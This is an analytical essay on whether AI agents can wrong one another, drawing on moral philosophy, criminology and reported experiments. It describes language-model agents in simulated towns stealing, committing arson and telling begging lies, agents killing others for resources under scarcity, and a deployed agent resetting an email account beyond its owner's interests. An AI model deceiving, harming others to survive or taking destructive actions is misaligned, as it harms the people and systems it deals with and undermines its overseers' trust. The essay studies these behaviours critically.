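# Offences between machine agents: what they would be and whether the machines could be held to account

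## What would it mean for one machine to wrong another?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues goals over many steps with little human direction. Banks, logistics companies and armed forces use such agents, and some agents now deal with one another without a person in between. In *A Criminology of Machines*, the criminologist Campedelli (2025) counts this as a third kind of social interaction, after dealings among people and dealings between people and machines, and the only kind in which no participant is alive. In morality and law, a person who cheats another is a wrongdoer, the person cheated is a victim with a complaint, and somebody usually has to pay. It is unclear whether any of this applies when one agent cheats another. The cheating agent may be incapable of doing wrong, the cheated agent may be incapable of being wronged, and their owners may not know that anything happened.

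### Two trading agents

Suppose two firms each run an agent on an exchange for trading computing time. Agent A acts for one firm and agent B for the other. (Each firm is its agent's principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for.) Both agents hold credits for processor time. A tells B that the exchange is about to freeze B's account and that B should move its credits to a safe address. The message is false and the address is A's own. B moves the credits. A then gets the company that hosts B to erase B's memory, the record of past dealings that B consults when it decides what to do. B's firm notices that B has stopped responding and restores it from an hour-old backup. B resumes trading with fewer credits and no record of anything since the backup, including the message and the transfer.

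The erasure affected only one instance, a running copy of a model with its own context and memory. The model is the trained network, stored as numbers called weights, and B's firm could start a thousand more copies from it that evening.

Something has clearly gone wrong here, but that could mean different things. It could mean that someone was harmed, in the sense that their interests were set back. B's firm was harmed, since it lost credits and an hour of trading. But harm and wrongdoing don't always occur together. If A had outbid B all afternoon, B's firm would have lost just as much money but would have had no grievance. And if B had checked with the exchange and ignored the message, nobody would have lost anything, but A would still have attempted a fraud.

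Or they might mean that A did a directed wrong, which is a wrong to someone in particular, who therefore has a complaint. If you break a promise to your neighbour, everyone on the street may disapprove, but only the neighbour can insist on an apology or let you off. So a rough way to find the victim of a wrong is to ask who would be in a position to forgive it. B's firm could forgive the loss of the credits, but it is much less clear whether B could forgive anything.

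A can wrong B in this full sense only if A is a moral agent, a being whose acts we can judge right or wrong, and B is a moral patient, a being whom others can wrong. Adult humans are both. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. Many philosophers hold that a moral patient must be sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad, though others dispute this.

Calling A and B "AI agents" does not settle any of this. Campedelli describes a standard view that ties agency to mental states such as beliefs and desires, on which AI agents have no agency, and a rival view that requires only observable interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. He adopts the rival view and says that the social side of agency, as he defines it, implies neither consciousness nor intent. A and B are both agents in this sense, but it would take a further argument to show that either is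 a moral agent.

Even if A acted wrongly, what should follow is still an open question. Moral responsibility means being a fit object of blame or praise, so A is morally responsible only if it makes sense to blame A for the lie, as it would not make sense to blame a storm for a flood. Accountability is broader. It means being open to demands for an answer, repair or a sanction (a penalty or restriction imposed because a rule was broken), and it does not require blame. The exchange could suspend A's account tomorrow without deciding whether A deserves it. Liability is a legal duty to pay, repair or undergo punishment. It can fall on a party who did nothing blameworthy, as when an employer pays for damage that an employee causes at work. An offence is a breach of a rule or duty for which someone, not necessarily whoever committed it, may have to answer.

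### A wrong to whom?

"Did A commit an offence against B?" can mean three different questions: did A wrong B itself, did B's owner suffer a wrong through B, or did A break the rules of the market? They are easy to confuse because all three seem to have the same answer in the example, but their answers differ when the details change.

A single firm might own both agents and stage the whole episode on its own machines to see how B copes. In that case no owner would have a complaint and no exchange would have rules for A to break, so any remaining wrong would have to be a wrong to B. Most people today would probably say there is none. That judgment assumes B has no interests of its own, and it would have to change if B turned out to have them.

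If we bring the two firms back and assume that B is not a moral patient, B's firm still has a good complaint against A's firm, even if it has none against A. B matters as property and as a channel through which someone deceived a company. A may also be only an instrument, like a pickpocket's trained monkey. Ordinary law is best equipped to handle this reading because it requires no moral claim about either machine.

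Lastly, suppose that A sends its false message to every agent on the exchange and all of them ignore it, so nobody loses anything. The exchange may still have a rule against false messages and good reason to enforce it, because a market full of them would stop working. The law has many offences of this sort, such as speeding on an empty road. In *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, Hörnle describes regulatory offences as part of a larger legal toolbox for preventing the risks that malfunctioning technology creates. Such a rule can be broken without a victim, human or otherwise, but enforcing it requires some way to attribute the act to A or A's firm.

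The three readings differ greatly in how much they require of the machines. A breach of market rules requires a rule and a record of who did what. A wrong to the owner requires an owner with interests, which is easy to find. A wrong to B requires B to be a moral patient. For that wrong to be A's own, A must also be a moral agent.

The readings also call for different remedies, which can conflict. If A's firm returns the credits and B's firm accepts them as full settlement, the dispute between the owners is over. But if B had its own complaint about the lost hour, its owner has given up that complaint too, much as a parent might settle a claim that belonged to a child.

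### Ashrafian's duty of brotherhood

Hutan Ashrafian, of Imperial College London, was among the first to treat wrongs between machines as a separate question. He did so in a paper published online in 2014, under the label "AIonAI" (artificial intelligence on artificial intelligence), and restated the case for a wider readership in a 2015 *Nature* essay, *Intelligent robots must uphold human rights*. He criticised the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for his fiction and which many discussions of robot ethics still start from. Under those laws a robot may not injure a human or let one come to harm, must obey human orders, and must protect its own existence. Ashrafian objects that they do not cover how robots should treat each other.

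A has broken none of the three laws unless the loss to B's firm counts as an injury to a human being. If A's firm ordered the fraud, the law of obedience would even require A to commit it.

Ashrafian gives two reasons for filling the gap, and they support different conclusions. The first is that if humans allowed sentient machines to commit injustices on one another, this might reflect poorly on our own humanity, even if no human was harmed. He compares it to the contempt people feel for animal fights staged as entertainment. Here the fault lies with people, who would have reason not to set machines against each other even if the machines had no complaint. The second is that a robot that respected the rights of humans but disregarded those of a fellow sentient machine would be acting unreasonably. On this view, the victim is a machine and the duty is one that machines owe. But this assumes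 that the second machine has rights, which a sceptic would want him to establish.

Ashrafian proposes a fourth law requiring robots whose reason and conscience are comparable to a human's to treat each other "in a spirit of brotherhood and sisterhood". The wording adapts the first article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and Ashrafian wanted an international charter for AIs to match that declaration. But his proposal had no equivalent of the declaration's twenty-nine further articles, which spell out what the first one requires.

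The proposal therefore leaves out a good deal. Ashrafian offers no test for reason and conscience, and his essay uses "sentient", "thinking" and "intelligent" interchangeably. The robots that owe the duty are also the only ones owed it, so a machine that could suffer but not reason would get no protection from the law. Brotherhood is little guide to trading. A's lie and the erasure are presumably unbrotherly, but it is unclear whether the law would forbid bluffing over a price, or buying up the credits that B needs before B can reach them. Human brothers do both, and some markets depend on such conduct. Finally, Asimov's laws come in an order of priority, but the essay does not rank the new law against the duty to obey. If A's firm had given the order, that ranking would matter most.

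Ashrafian had already supplied some of this detail in *Artificial Intelligence and Robot Responsibilities* (2014), which adapts two declarations of human responsibilities from the 1990s to machines. In the paper, "responsibility" means an obligation, whereas in this account it means being open to blame. The adapted duties include truthfulness, respect for integrity and a right to a remedy, all of which would seem to apply to A's conduct. They also include the golden rule, not to do to others what you do not wish done to yourself, which helps only if A has wishes about how it is treated. Under the adapted duties, everyone has a primary responsibility to treat humans humanely and, where this creates no conflict, a secondary one to treat artificially intelligent individuals humanely. Robots would also have to put human security above their own.

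In the same paper, Ashrafian notes that animals show empathy, reciprocity and something like a sense of duty, yet we no longer put them on trial, because praising or blaming them would be nonsensical. He expects sentient and rational robots to be different, since they would have the psychological qualities that make a being morally and legally responsible. On his account, then, the duty of brotherhood applies to machines that do not exist yet, and in *Nature* he calls intelligent robots science fiction.

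He also suggests a legal status modelled on that of free foreigners in ancient Rome, who had the protection of the law without the full rights of citizens. Robots with this status could not own land or a business. If B cannot own a business, it presumably does not own the credits it trades with, so the theft would wrong B's firm and only the erasure could wrong B.

Ashrafian opens that paper with a story that shows how easy it is to overlook the machine victim. Two nations at war send robots into battle. One side's robots destroy all the opposing robots, then stop to treat enemy children who have been throwing things at them, and so lose the ground they had won. Ashrafian asks whether the robots should have helped the children and what moral responsibility a self-conscious machine has in general, but he does not ask whether the robots owed anything to the ones they destroyed.

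### How criminologists sort the conduct

Campedelli wants criminologists to study what machines do to and with each other now, without waiting for conscience or sentience. For this he needs categories that fit existing software, and he proposes three, based on the kind of norm an act breaks.

Deviant conduct departs from technical, social or ethical expectations, even if it violates no formal rule. Unlawful conduct breaks a codified rule, such as a contract, a regulation or a civil statute. Criminal conduct is the narrower set of acts that criminal law prohibits and punishes. His examples include fraud and unauthorised intrusion into a system. He separates the three to avoid calling everything a crime too early, while still noticing deviance that may signal something worse.

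A's acts that afternoon can fall into all three categories. The false message, taken alone, is merely deviant if the exchange has no rule about what agents may tell each other, but unlawful if the terms of membership forbid false statements. Taking the credits by deception looks like fraud, and getting B's memory erased looks like unauthorised interference with a computer, so both would probably be crimes if a person had done them. Whether they can be crimes when A does them depends on whether the law treats A as a person, which at present it does not.

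The categories are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Campedelli's example of deviance is two agents that collude to distort prices in an online market without doing anything explicitly illegal. In the same article, he lists collusion among pricing algorithms as a case of AI agents violating the law. Both can be right, since competition law differs between places and depends on details such as whether the parties communicated. The same exchange of messages between two agents may therefore be deviant in one country and unlawful in another.

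He also separates systems by where the bad conduct comes from. In a maliciously aligned system, humans have built in the illicit goal and are fairly directly responsible for the conduct. In what he calls unplanned emergent deviance, the conduct arises from the interaction of agents that nobody designed to misbehave. The example of A and B could fit either category. A's firm may have built A to swindle, or it may have told A to acquire credits cheaply and A may have found, over many trades, that false warnings work. B's loss is the same in both cases, but it is far harder to say who should answer for it in the second.

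Neither of Campedelli's distinctions depends on who the victim is, so they can be used with any of the three readings but cannot help us choose one. In his price-fixing case, the two machines are accomplices and the victims are human customers.

An older scheme, from *Artificial intelligence and crime* (Hayward and Maas, 2021), does sort cases by the position of the machine, into crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. In crimes with AI, the system is a tool. In one of the paper's cases, fraudsters cloned a chief executive's voice and got a subsidiary to transfer $243,000. Crimes against AI are attacks that exploit a system's weaknesses, for instance by feeding it corrupted training data or by placing stickers on a road so that a self-driving car swerves. In crimes by AI, the system acts as an intermediary with some independence. The paper cites a 2016 experiment in which a trading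 agent learned by trial and error that placing deceptive orders was profitable.

A's fraud on B is both a crime by AI and a crime against AI, but the scheme has no heading for the combination. This is because Hayward and Maas grouped the threats by how criminals might use AI, which assumes a human criminal from the start. An earlier survey by King and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (2019), had grouped them by type of offence, such as theft or fraud.

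They did see part of the gap. In a footnote in the 2026 Portuguese translation, *Inteligência Artificial e Crime*, they mention a hypothetical fourth category, crimes against AI as a "person" that holds rights, which would depend on the law first granting AI that status. They do not develop the idea, but the translation uses a different preposition for ordinary attacks on AI systems to keep "against" free for this meaning. Such a category would let B count as a victim, but it would not single out cases in which the offender is also a machine.

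More recent work has not filled this gap. Maras (2026), in *AI crime*, keeps a category of crimes against the machine, meaning offences against the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, systems and networks. Erasing B's memory fits that description well, since it destroyed data and put a system out of action for a time. But Maras has in mind criminals who use AI, and the description would fit equally well if A had wiped a spreadsheet.

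## What have machine agents done to one another so far?

In the spring of 2026 a New York company, Emergence AI, let AI agents run five simulated towns for fifteen days. It counted no crimes in one town and 683 in another. Journalists reported the story in several languages, and the OECD's public log of AI incidents has an entry on it, *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026). The entry's text is machine-written and does not represent the OECD's official view.

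The people who built the towns decided what counted as a crime in these totals, and it is not obvious that any agent was wronged.

### Five towns, ten agents each

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five towns, each with more than forty places, including a town hall, a library, homes and a police station. The same ten characters, with the same names and jobs, lived in each town. The only planned difference was the language model running them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran all ten agents in the first town, Grok 4.1 Fast in the second, Gemini 3 Flash in the third and GPT-5-mini in the fourth. The fifth, called the Mixed world, had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents.

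Agents acted by calling more than 120 tools, which are functions the software carries out on request, such as walking somewhere, sending a message or voting. Each agent started with three credits and needed credits to recharge its energy, which fell constantly. An agent died if its energy reached zero. To earn credits, agents pitched their achievements to one another every few days and voted on who deserved a grant. They could also give credits away or steal them.

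The agents could also make laws. Proposals at the town hall passed with 70% support, and a background program then put them into effect. A proposal could amend the constitution, sanction an agent or permanently remove one. Removal by vote and running out of energy were the two ways an agent could die.

### What counted as a crime

Akkil and colleagues used "crime" to mean punching another agent, stealing its credits or setting fire to a building. They counted only completed acts, so they left out failed thefts, although most legal systems would punish the attempt. They counted lies separately.

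It is hard to find out how much a punch harmed its victim. The catalogue of tools lists the effect as "Damages target" but gives no amount. Each agent could see four measures of its own condition (knowledge, self-care, energy and influence), none of which was health. Agents died only from lack of energy or from a vote, so a beating could have killed only by draining energy, and the researchers do not mention that it did. The benefit to the attacker is much clearer. Every agent's standing instructions listed punching as a way to restore influence, along with hugging, kissing and writing good blog posts, although the same instructions described physical violence as criminal.

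Theft did more obvious damage. A thief took everything the victim had, up to ten credits, and because credits bought energy, a theft could in principle starve the victim. The thief then ran home automatically, but the victim and anyone nearby knew who had done it. A fire emptied a building and kept everyone out for four hours. Agents recharged at home, so under these rules an agent whose home was on fire could not have recharged until the fire burned out.

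The designers gave the agents a tool for each crime, so the agents did not have to come up with the crimes themselves. The designers also described the tools in loaded terms, calling theft "a criminal act" and reserving arson for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". For a language model trained on a great many stories, such a description is close to an instruction to play that character. Some of the job descriptions also encouraged harmful behaviour. The conflict mediator was told to "manufacture productive conflict", with physical confrontations suggested as one means, and the intelligence specialist was told to take what it could.

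Akkil and colleagues say they included the criminal tools to create genuine moral dilemmas. But an agent that burns down a town hall under these instructions may only be playing a role it was offered. The fire is therefore weak evidence of what the same model would do with a real building, and even weaker evidence of what it judges to be wrong.

The casting notes can't be the whole explanation, though, because they were identical in all five towns, and Claude's agents burned nothing despite having the same invitation to arson.

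### Crimes, votes and survivors

The crime totals below come from the company's own blog post, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*. The other figures come from the paper.

| World | Completed crimes | Verified lies | Voting | Alive at the end, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 18 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 10 |
| Gemini | 683 | 5 | moderate turnout, 55–85% in favour | 10 |
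| Mixed | 352 | 12 | highest turnout, close to 55% in favour | 3 |
| Grok | 183 | 4 | few proposals, high approval | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | no votes cast | 0 |

Grok's town, which received a lot of press attention, died out in about four days. Gemini's town had more crimes in total, mainly because it lasted longer. Both towns averaged roughly 46 crimes a day.

Trouble in Grok's town started within hours. At 18:25 on the first day an agent called Blackbox punched one called Anchor, and Anchor punched back within the minute. About an hour later Flora threatened Anchor and then stole its credits. Anchor called Flora a thief and demanded double the sum back, threatening a bounty if Flora refused. Anchor thus treated the act as an offence, although it may only have been repeating the designers' label for the tool. By the end of the day five agents had committed violations. According to Huxiu's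 *AI社会实验* (2026), a Chinese account of the experiment, the town's crimes eventually included more than a hundred assaults and six fires, one of which destroyed the police station.

Towns with more crime did not necessarily have more deaths. Gemini's town had the most crimes but no deaths, while GPT-5-mini's had two crimes and all its agents died within seven days. In *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, Angelo (2026) attributes those deaths to the agents forgetting to prioritise their own survival. Running out of energy was the worst thing that could happen to an agent, but letting a neighbour run out was not on the list of crimes.

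These numbers deserve only limited trust as a comparison of models. Each row of the table describes one run. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and report that the broad pattern held while the figures varied, but they give neither the number of runs nor the spread. The ten agents in a town are also not ten independent observations, because they react to one another. Blackbox's punch provoked Anchor's, and a single quarrel on the first evening could account for many later entries in the log. The researchers decline to rank the models, and they used cheaper versions from each company, not the flagships. The gap between none and several hundred is harder to attribute to chance, if it did recur in every run.

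### The lies

Claude's town had no crimes but more verified lies than any other town. Nearly all of the lies were begging fraud. An agent told one neighbour after another that it had no credits and was about to shut down, and asked each for one credit, although the town's ledger showed that it still had some.

Akkil and colleagues found these cases by having another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 logged actions and flag possible deception. They then checked every flag against the ledger and the other records. The model had repeatedly flagged agents for making up thefts and fires that had really happened. In the Mixed world, only 12 of 28 flags remained after this check.

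Even the verified counts need careful reading. A lie told to five neighbours counts as five, and all 29 flags in Claude's town came from about six episodes. Grok's four lies came from a town that lasted only a few days, so the daily rates are closer than the totals. The researchers also left 11 of the 29 flags out of Claude's total because they belonged to declared experiments, in which agents planned to publish a false claim and measure how the town responded. A human researcher who deceives volunteers usually needs some form of permission, and the ledger does not show whether the other agents in Claude's town had given theirs.

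Lying may not even have broken a rule. Akkil and colleagues write that the agents had explicit prohibitions on theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, and that the constitution was one place to find them. But its five founding articles, which they reprint in full, forbid none of those things. The bans on violence, theft and arson appear in the instructions and the tool descriptions. The researchers reprint no ban on lying, and they define the category that contains lies as acts that break no explicit prohibition. In Campedelli's terms, a lie told while begging was therefore deviant but perhaps not unlawful.

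That is odd, because a begging lie that worked took a credit from a particular victim, and agents needed credits to stay alive. A punch, which was a crime, caused no stated loss. Ranking the five towns by crime alone therefore relies on a list of crimes that has little to do with how much the victims lost.

Most attempts at corruption failed. Grok's agents offered to buy votes about twenty-five times and offered bribes five times, but across all five towns the researchers could verify only two bought votes and no completed bribe. In one of those two cases, the recipient returned the money. In Gemini's town, an agent filed a complaint with a false account of a theft, which did not match the action log.

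### Kade's three offences

Who did what matters most in the Mixed world, because its agents ran on different models. Akkil and colleagues attribute 237 violations there to individual agents, but they do not explain why the company's post reports 352 crimes. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237. The third Gemini agent, Anchor, committed only three, even though it was the conflict mediator and the designers had encouraged it to seek physical confrontations. Neither the model nor the job description, then, predicts very well which agents would commit the most violations.

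Other details are also shaky. The researchers credit Flora with 56 fires in their account of the town, but their table lists 28 for Flora and 55 for the whole town.

The most discussed offender is Kade, who ran on Claude and committed three offences in 4,122 actions in the Mixed world. Kade had committed none in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town. In the Mixed world, Flora burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On the tenth day Kade threatened Flora, listing the fires, and then stole from Flora twice. The other Claude agent in that world, Lovely, committed no offences.

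Akkil and colleagues use the term "normative drift" to mean that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the population around it. Emergence AI makes the stronger claim that Claude-based agents took up intimidation and theft when they lived among others. *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, by Desmarais, likewise reports that Claude agents contributed to the Mixed world's crime. The plural is wrong, since the paper's own figures show only one.

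Drift is also a questionable description of what Kade did. If Kade had picked up a general habit of stealing from its neighbours, we would expect it to steal from several of them, but it took credits only from the agent that had burned its home. If a person did the same, most of us would call it theft, but also revenge, and would think the arson relevant. A Claude agent in the all-Claude town might have had the same disposition and never met anyone who provoked it. Three acts by one agent are not enough evidence to tell whether Kade drifted or already had this disposition.

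Some better evidence suggests that an agent's companions affect how often it commits offences. Grok's agents committed offences in 4.6% of their actions when they lived among themselves and in 0.4% in the Mixed world. But only three Grok agents lived in the Mixed world, and one of them, Blackbox, committed nine of their ten offences.

Kade could also have filed a complaint at the police station, but Akkil and colleagues describe no police. The four background programs that administered each town dealt with proposals, the newspaper, blog posts and computer code. The punching tool's description included a warning that assault "may result in consequences", but the only formal consequence was whatever the other agents would vote for. The founding constitution provided nobody to investigate, though it kept an agent answerable after it changed its name or split into copies, unless the other agents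 agreed to let it off.

Violations in the Mixed world levelled off in the second week. According to Emergence AI, seven of the ten agents were dead by then, which is a simpler explanation than the one the researchers suggest, that the population may have developed some internal restraint.

### Mira's vote

Mira's death got more attention than any other. Emergence AI reports that after a breakdown in governance and relationships, Mira "cast the decisive vote for her own removal". In its diary, Mira called the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Infobae's *El experimento más extraño con IA* (2026) adds that Mira and Flora had become romantic partners, grew frustrated with the state of their town and burned the town hall, a pier and an office tower. Mira then showed signs of guilt, voted for its own removal and left Flora a message about meeting again in the permanent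 archive.

The accounts disagree about where this happened. Infobae places it in the Gemini town. Huxiu places it in the Mixed world, as does SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation*. The company's post does not name the town, and the name Mira is no help because every town had one. (The Mira in Grok's town was among the begging frauds, and held about fifteen credits while claiming to be dying.)

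The survivor counts mostly settle which world Mira was removed from. In the published runs, all ten original agents survived in both the Gemini and Claude towns, so neither town can have removed anyone. GPT-5-mini's agents never voted. That leaves Grok's town and the Mixed world, and only the Mixed world fits the press accounts, since Mira and Flora both ran on Gemini there. Infobae probably mistook a Gemini agent in the Mixed world for an agent in the Gemini world. Some doubt remains because the company ran every configuration several times and does not identify the run, so a Gemini town in an unpublished run could also have lost its Mira.

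Mira consented to a removal that its neighbours were carrying out, though much of the coverage presented it as a machine choosing to delete itself. No agent could remove itself alone, because a removal needed 70% support. In a full town of ten agents that meant seven votes, so Mira's could be decisive only if six others had also voted for the removal.

If this was the published Mixed run, the neighbours had reason to vote for Mira's removal, because it had committed 102 violations, including 25 fires. Read that way, the vote is the clearest case in any of the five towns of an agent being held to account by other agents for what it had done, though whether removal can punish a machine is a separate question. The voters may instead have been granting a request. The company's description of the background supports either reading, and the diary entry doesn't settle the matter because it gives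 Mira's reasons, not the voters'. The entry's tone is not very surprising, since the system that wrote it had instructions full of talk about identity, core beliefs and fulfilment.

In the Mixed world, an agent named Lovely, whose job was to preserve the town's history, laid 47 bricks in a monument with five columns for agents who had died there.

Nobody outside the towns had to answer for what happened in them. A single company ran every agent and every building, like the firm that stages a fraud between its own two agents, so only the agents could have been wronged. The company would have had a part in any such wrong, since it chose to make the criminal tools available. The software already blocked other actions when their conditions were not met, such as using the library's research tools from somewhere else, and the designers could have made arson impossible in the same way.

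### Killing for food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025) ran a sparser, less theatrical simulation the previous year, described in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*. They put language-model agents into a world modelled on Sugarscape, a simulation in which simple agents roam a grid gathering food. The language-model agents used up energy and died when it ran out. They could gather resources, share them, reproduce or attack one another.

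The agents shared and reproduced when resources were plentiful, but under scarcity, agents running on several models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 2.5, killed others to take their resources. Under extreme scarcity, the attack rate in the strongest models rose above 80%. In a separate test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a zone of lethal poison. Many abandoned the task, and compliance fell from 100% to 33%.

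These attacks are worse in one respect than anything in Emergence World, because the victim lost everything it had. Masumori and Ikegami call them aggression and attribute them to survival habits the models absorbed in training, but do not treat them as crimes. In one of Emergence AI's towns, the same killing would presumably have carried a warning label and been counted in the crime statistics.

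Nobody was held to account for the agents' killings, and scarcity also complicates the moral question. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy, but they served only six months, because hardly anyone thought them ordinary murderers. If an agent had a life to lose, we might have to make similar allowances. If it did not, a hungry agent that attacks its neighbour is making a move in a game that rewards attacking.

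### Agents with real email accounts

Simulated agents can damage only simulated property. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues report a three-week study from February 2026 that came closer to ordinary use. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging, files and scheduled tasks. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. (One of the Claude agents was also called Mira, but it has no connection with the arsonist.) Each agent had an email account, its own virtual machine, which it controlled almost completely, and a place on a chat server, where it could talk to its owner and in some cases to other agents. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make things go wrong.

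They often succeeded. Among the failures were agents that obeyed people who did not own them, leaked private information or used computing resources uncontrollably. Two kinds of failure involved more than one machine, with unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another and agents sharing libellous material with each other. Neither is much like an assault by one agent on another. An agent that picks up an unsafe practice may be worse off for it, but its owner and whoever it deals with next bear the risk. Libel among agents damages a reputation, which need not belong to an agent.

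One case shows how blame can be spread across more than one party. A researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to keep a fictional password secret, and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it offered to reset the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. The researcher approved this, and did so again when Ash asked a second time. Ash then disabled its own email program, and its owner lost the use of the agent's email.

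If anyone was at fault, the candidates include the researcher who kept pushing, the owner who had given Ash broad powers, the company that trained the model and the team that set the system up without following OpenClaw's security advice. Shapira and colleagues do not include Ash. They state that by "responsibility" they mean the accountability of people and institutions, and that they make no claim about the machines' moral agency. That choice suits their evidence, because people initiated most of what the agents did, and the agents rarely used their opportunities to act on their own, even when instructed to.

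Agents in ordinary use already meet in much larger numbers. Shapira and colleagues mention Moltbook, a discussion site restricted to AI agents, which had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of opening. It is an obvious place to look for offences between deployed agents, but the number of registrations is not evidence of how the agents treat one another.

### Did Wikipedia's bots fight?

An older dispute, over bots on Wikipedia, is a reason to treat all these counts with caution. Volunteers have long used these small programs to repair links, correct formatting and undo vandalism. Most of them follow fixed rules and are far simpler than an AI agent.

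*Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova and colleagues, 2017) examined how often Wikipedia bots undid one another's edits between 2001 and 2010. On the English Wikipedia, each bot undid other bots' edits 105 times on average over the decade, while human editors undid each other's about three times. The paper describes these exchanges as sterile "fights", some of which lasted years.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017) disagreed in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. They studied what Wikipedia's bots were doing when they undid each other's work, and concluded that the great majority of cases were routine and even collaborative.

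Bots that are cooperating can look in the edit log as if they are fighting. Suppose editors rename an article, and a bot updates an old title so that it forwards readers to the new name. Later the editors restore the original name, and a second bot changes the forwarding back. The second bot has exactly undone the first one's edit, but both did what their operators wanted and neither got in the other's way.

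Emergence AI's totals are open to the same kind of objection. A theft in its log is a successful call to the theft tool, so Kade's thefts from the arsonist count the same as Flora's thefts from anyone. The log doesn't record whether an act was an assault, revenge or role-play. Akkil and colleagues discovered this problem when they checked the lies and had to discard so many of the flags, but they did not check the punches in a similar way.

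Wikipedia makes a human operator responsible for each bot. The operator has to get the community's approval before running the bot and deal with complaints afterwards. An administrator can block a bot that is causing trouble.

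## Must the victim be able to suffer?

As far as anyone knows, the punches in Emergence AI's towns hurt nobody, and many people would conclude that they wronged nobody either. The reasoning behind this has three steps:

1. You can wrong a being only if it has interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it.
2. A being has interests only if something matters to it.
3. Nothing matters to a being that cannot feel.

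If all three are true, only a sentient being can be the victim of a wrong, so A cannot wrong a B that feels nothing, whatever A does to it. The argument requires that the victim be able to suffer, not that the act actually cause suffering. If you take a few coins from a sleeping man and he never misses them, he suffers nothing, but he still counts as your victim because he can suffer.

### Feinberg's car and Singer's stone

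Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, gave a classic defence of the first two steps. He argued that only beings with interests can have rights. Someone must be able to act on a right-holder's behalf, and the right-holder must be able to benefit in its own person, and neither makes sense for a thing that has no good of its own. People may have a duty to look after the Taj Mahal, for example, but they don't do it for the building's own sake, because a building has no wishes, urges or aims. Similarly, a car needs petrol to run, but running out isn't bad for the car itself.

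The victim doesn't have to be clever. Feinberg thought that if a trustee stole money left for a dog's care, a lawyer could press the dog's claim, even though the dog cannot sue or understand embezzlement. By the same reasoning, B could be the victim of a fraud without understanding fraud or being a moral agent.

But B would need more than a tendency to move in some direction. Feinberg denied that trees have interests, even though they grow towards the light. He held that interests are built out of desires and aims, which require something like belief. A creature that came into existence "wound up" to pursue something, with no beliefs about it, would not really desire it.

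None of this requires the victim to be able to suffer. Feinberg's list of what mere things lack includes unconscious drives and goals as well as conscious wishes. He did say that trees cannot know pleasure or pain, but he attributed this to their having no conscious wants or goals. In 1974 he had little reason to separate feelings from beliefs and aims, since the creatures he discussed that had beliefs and aims also had feelings. A machine might have beliefs and aims without feelings, and his essay doesn't cover that case.

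The philosopher Peter Singer completed the argument a year later in *Animal Liberation*, where he called the capacity for suffering and enjoyment a prerequisite for having interests at all. A mouse has an interest in not being kicked because it can suffer, whereas a stone, which cannot suffer, has no interests.

However, the stone and the mouse differ both in whether they feel and in whether they want anything, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. In *Desire fulfilment and consciousness*, Mogensen points to a tension between Singer's requirement and the popular theory that your life goes well when your desires are fulfilled. If getting what you want is good for you, it is not obvious why you must also be able to enjoy it. Singer has since adopted a hedonistic theory, on which only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse. That removes the tension, but a hedonist's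 reason for excluding unfeeling machines won't persuade anyone who isn't a hedonist.

### Vulcans

Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, imagines beings that have wants but no feelings. These "philosophical Vulcans" consciously see, think and act but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or distress. They may still have projects, such as advancing science or helping their families, which they pursue because they judge them important.

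David Chalmers imagines Vulcans, conscious beings who feel no pleasure or pain. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to avoid an hour's drive, and that you shouldn't kill five to save one ordinary human. He thinks killing a Vulcan is roughly as serious as killing a human. If he is right, a victim need not be able to suffer.

Chalmers's second argument may persuade readers who don't share this intuition. Imagine people whose joys and pains are all extremely faint. If they matter as much as everyone else, it is puzzling that losing the last trace of feeling should make someone not matter at all. If they matter only a fraction as much, then emotionally flat people who already exist must matter less than excitable ones, which Chalmers also calls monstrous. This is a good argument against making moral status proportional to feeling, but it is less effective against a threshold, because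 every threshold has something just below it. A critic could ask Chalmers why the faintest conscious thought should make such a difference when a being without it would have little or no status.

Declan Smithies, who defends the requirement of feeling, objects that Vulcans have no good reasons to do anything. He borrows the case of Radioman, who turns on every radio he passes simply because he is disposed to. Radioman doesn't want music or news and gets no pleasure from turning the radios on. It is hard to see why anyone should help him do it. Chalmers replies that Vulcans are different because they act on judgments about what is worth doing. He adds that neuroscientists distinguish the brain systems for wanting something from those for liking it, and argue that each can operate without the other.

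Luke Roelofs accepts that Vulcans count, but thinks it would go too far to include every conscious being. On his view, a being has moral status if it has conscious states that motivate it by presenting it with reasons to act. Pain does this, and so does a Vulcan's conviction that an experiment is worth finishing. Chalmers thinks even this view may be too narrow. He imagines a pure thinker who contemplates mathematics without sensation, feeling or any motivation to act, and says it would be seriously wrong to kill such a being. But it isn't clear that anyone could work through a proof without some wish to finish it, and Chalmers concedes that a thinker with no motivation may be impossible.

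The compromise seems to me the most useful version for a dispute between two trading agents, because it captures why we sympathise with the Vulcans. We can imagine a Vulcan objecting if we interrupted its experiment.

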